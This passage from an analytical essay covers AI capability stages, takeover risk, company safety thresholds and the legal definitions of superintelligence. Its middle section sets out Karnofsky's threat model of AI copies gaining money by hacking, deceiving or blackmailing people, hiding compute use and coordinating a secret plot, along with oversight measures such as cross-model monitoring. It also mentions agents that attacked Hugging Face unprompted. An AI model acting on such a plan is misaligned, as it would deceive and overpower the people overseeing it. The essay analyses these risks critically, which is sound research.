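Robots could remove this limit, but Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon. Cotra thinks poor software is the main thing holding robots back, so better AI would quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either, because robot hands are clumsy and parts wear out. One company's sidewalk delivery robots already worked well when he wrote about them six years ago, but they still aren't common. Lee expects that after someone builds a robot with all the necessary abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years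 to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

Simple arithmetic supports a delay of about that length. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production annually, they would need about 13 years to reach a total of 100 million. AI could speed this up by designing better factories, but even exponential growth takes time when it starts from a small base.

#### Slow adoption

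Organizations also take time to change. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to argue that AI's economic effects will also take decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

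The comparison with electric motors is weaker for AI that matches people at every task than for today's AI. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI that matched skilled managers and engineers could plan its own introduction. New companies could also start with AI staff and take customers from old ones. Laws, licenses and customers' trust would still take time to change, so adoption would probably be fast in software and slow in medicine.

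Genewein and colleagues argue that a large change, which they call *cognitive industrialization*, is likely even if AI abilities stop improving. As the cost of running existing models falls, the mental work these models can do would become a cheap commodity sold by many suppliers. The tasks that still needed people would then limit output, giving companies a strong reason to automate those tasks too.

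### Could human-level AI defeat humanity?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. His argument has three steps:

1. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the same computers.
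2. The copies could get money and hardware by hacking and doing remote work, and could pay, deceive or blackmail people into helping them.
3. A population of that size, with human-level skills and a shared aim of taking power, could win a conflict with humanity.

#### Numbers

The number of AI copies that can run depends mostly on how much computation training takes. If training takes 10^30 calculations and each copy uses 10^14 per second, the same computers can run about 300 million copies for a year. If training takes only 10^27, they can run about 300,000, which would match the workforce of a large company but not rival humanity.

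The smaller number, 300,000 copies, would grow to 300 million in three years if the company's effective computing power grew tenfold per year, as in the earlier copying calculation. But the company would also want to use its computers to serve customers and train new models, so a huge number of copies secretly working on something else would leave a lot of computing time unaccounted for.

#### Coordination

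Hundreds of millions of people could never keep a plot secret. Even with only 1,000 plotters, if each independently had a 0.1% chance of giving it away, there would be a 63% chance that somebody would. The choices of AI copies aren't independent, so if one copy of a model would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too. For the same reason, the plot could hardly begin if one copy would report it, because nearly all the others would as well.

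Copies also have to find each other and agree on a plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this without instructions, but in experiments, teams of agents still lose information and repeat one another's mistakes. Companies could make coordination harder by limiting communication between copies and using different models to watch them.

#### Motive

Karnofsky's essay is about what would happen if the copies wanted power, and he argues separately that they might. Developers train AI by rewarding results, so a model may learn aims they didn't intend, and money and control are useful for almost any aim. This makes the motive possible but doesn't show it is likely. The unintended aims could also be harmless, or conflict with those of other models.

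The argument is strongest on numbers, because AI companies already copy their models. It is less convincing about victory, because even after winning, the AIs would need people to keep the power plants and chip factories running. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if robots did nearly everything else. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving people orders through cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Workers would also have considerable power over the AIs because they could refuse to repair the generators.

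Karnofsky's conclusion is therefore plausible if there are cheap robots or many human collaborators, but much less plausible if a company has just reached all-task parity.

### Ability and power

Power requires resources, access to important systems and enough cooperation from others, as well as ability. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without having power over any of them. Similarly, an individually superhuman AI might be a brilliant adviser with no authority. If a government let an AI run its army, that AI could be very powerful even with ordinary abilities.

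#### The case for a decisive advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. One argument that group-superhuman AI would provide such a lead is based on speed. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* suggests picturing many AIs that are each better than the top human expert and run at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a one-month lead would give the leader more than eight years of extra thinking time. The leader could use that time to find flaws in its rivals' computers, design new weapons and improve its own AI, which would extend the lead.

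Some politicians hold a version of this view. At the White House in September 2026, President Trump said "you're probably not going to have a second place" in the race for superintelligence, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

An advantage could also go to the people who control the AI. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and many coups fail because those people refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report that AI could remove this protection by doing their work. This danger doesn't require the AI to have any aims of its own, and it could arise before AI outperforms groups, since all-task parity might be enough to replace most officials.

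#### Limits on what thinking can do

Some problems stay hard no matter who works on them. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A computer a million times as fast can try every combination of a numerical passcode only six digits longer in the same time. Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure aging or restore the planet's climate.

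An AI might not need to solve the hard version of a problem. For example, it could persuade someone to reveal a passcode instead of cracking it. To defeat its rivals, it would only have to be better than they are, which may be possible with abilities far below any physical limit.

#### Infrastructure and rivals

AI runs on chips that a few companies make, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Governments know where most of these buildings are and could cut off their power. This is a strong safeguard against an AI that acts alone, if people notice in time and agree to use it. It is weaker if the economy depends on the AI, because switching it off might also shut down banks and hospitals. It offers no protection if the government itself is misusing the AI.

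Rival companies also limit each other's power. Several now have models of similar ability, so a company a few weeks ahead would probably face competitors with nearly the same capabilities. How far ahead a company is then matters more than which stage it has reached. At the present pace, a lead of a few weeks would be a modest commercial advantage, but if AI research speeds up sharply, it could become an enormous gap in capability. Rival AIs might also cooperate against people, so having several is safer only if they have different aims and owners.

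#### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that intelligence by itself leads to power. They argue that people became powerful through their tools and knowledge, while their brains hardly changed. They see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI, who will become more capable as it improves. They recommend making society more resilient, for example through better cybersecurity, instead of trying to prevent superintelligence.

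"AI as Normal Technology" also made two testable predictions: that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, and that the same would hold for persuading people to act against their own interests. Since then, AI has won a large forecasting tournament and has outperformed professionals at persuading people to donate to charity. Neither result refutes the predictions, because the tournament didn't compare AI with well-organized teams and giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests. But both predictions seem less likely to hold than they did in 2025.

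Their view fits the evidence on jobs well but is harder to defend for the highest stage. People who work with AI are a useful counterweight only while they add something, and chess players eventually stopped improving their programs' play. If the same happened in business and war, organizations that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. People could still forbid putting AI in charge, but that would take a deliberate decision and probably an agreement between countries.

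AI that outperforms groups of people would probably give its owner a decisive advantage only if nobody else caught up for a long time and the owner also had factories, energy and some way to prevent interference. This stage is still dangerous because such AI makes each of these conditions easier to meet.

### Thresholds in company rules

AI companies have written some of these stages into their safety policies. The most relevant thresholds are for AI that does AI research, since such AI could lead quickly to the higher stages. The wording in the table comes from Anthropic's May 2026 policy, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

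| Company and threshold | What the AI must do | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Rate of progress |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | A single engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A single scientist or a rate of progress |
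| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A team |

In 2025, Anthropic's lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but acknowledged that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, it published a version of its policy that replaced the threshold with a new one.

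In April, it clarified that AI must double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. If research also needs computing power, doubling research labor makes progress only 1.4 times as fast under the square-root formula from the discussion of experiments, so AI would have to quadruple that labor to reach the threshold.

Before releasing an AI, a company can test whether it matches a single researcher, but the result doesn't show what thousands of copies could do together. A rate of progress includes everything that matters, but the company can measure an increase only after it has happened. OpenAI's policy therefore uses both, with the superhuman scientist as a leading indicator and faster progress as a lagging one. Google DeepMind's choice of a team as the reference is a reasonable compromise, though a team at Google could be five people or fifty.

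The companies also disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. AI that tripled the pace of progress would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup sustained for several months. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change, since Constantin reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

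These definitions could matter outside the companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI also notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't implement the required safeguards. Under the 2026 versions, Anthropic can still pause but, according to its April update, may not have to.

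### Superintelligence in law and politics

US officials now use "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on September 29 that replaces "artificial intelligence" with the new term in government documents. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) had pointed out a week earlier that the term already had a technical meaning.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order defines "super intelligence" the way existing law defines AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films is therefore a "super intelligence" under the order, although it may not even have reached single-task parity.

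The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but didn't require him to publish it. Only Congress can change the law. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Trump said in late November that the head of the US financial regulator would soon make the term mandatory, but didn't explain who would have to use it.

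Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. These commitments apply to "frontier models", so no company has to decide whether its model is superintelligent. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no single testing method. An auditor would therefore have no standard way to report that a model had reached the next stage.

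The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Apart from the conditions about autonomy and self-modification, this is a lower standard than parity at all tasks, because the AI only has to match humans in most of them. A system could therefore be a superintelligence under the bill even if a skilled professional still did better work at many tasks.

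The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. They describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". If "all humans" means each person separately, the ban would begin at the individually superhuman stage. If it means everyone together, companies could build AI that outperformed any research institute, as long as it didn't outperform humanity as a whole. Most signatories surely intended something closer to the first meaning, but a law would have to make that explicit.

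| Text | Human reference | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2026 | None | None, since it covers all AI |
| White House accord, 2026 | None reported | None, since it covers frontier models |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | "Human", not further specified | Slightly below all-task parity |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "All humans" | Individually superhuman or above |

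#### The AGI clause

A lot of money depended on such a definition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology was to end once OpenAI reached AGI. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves plenty of room for argument about when OpenAI has reached AGI. Keep the Future Human mentions leaked documents that reportedly defined AGI in the contract as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. A revenue target is easy to check, but a company could reach it by selling a mediocre product to a billion people.

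In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide, and reports that Microsoft also got rights through 2032 to models built after AGI. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less than before if OpenAI had declared AGI. In April 2026, the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032, but other companies can now get one too, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress.
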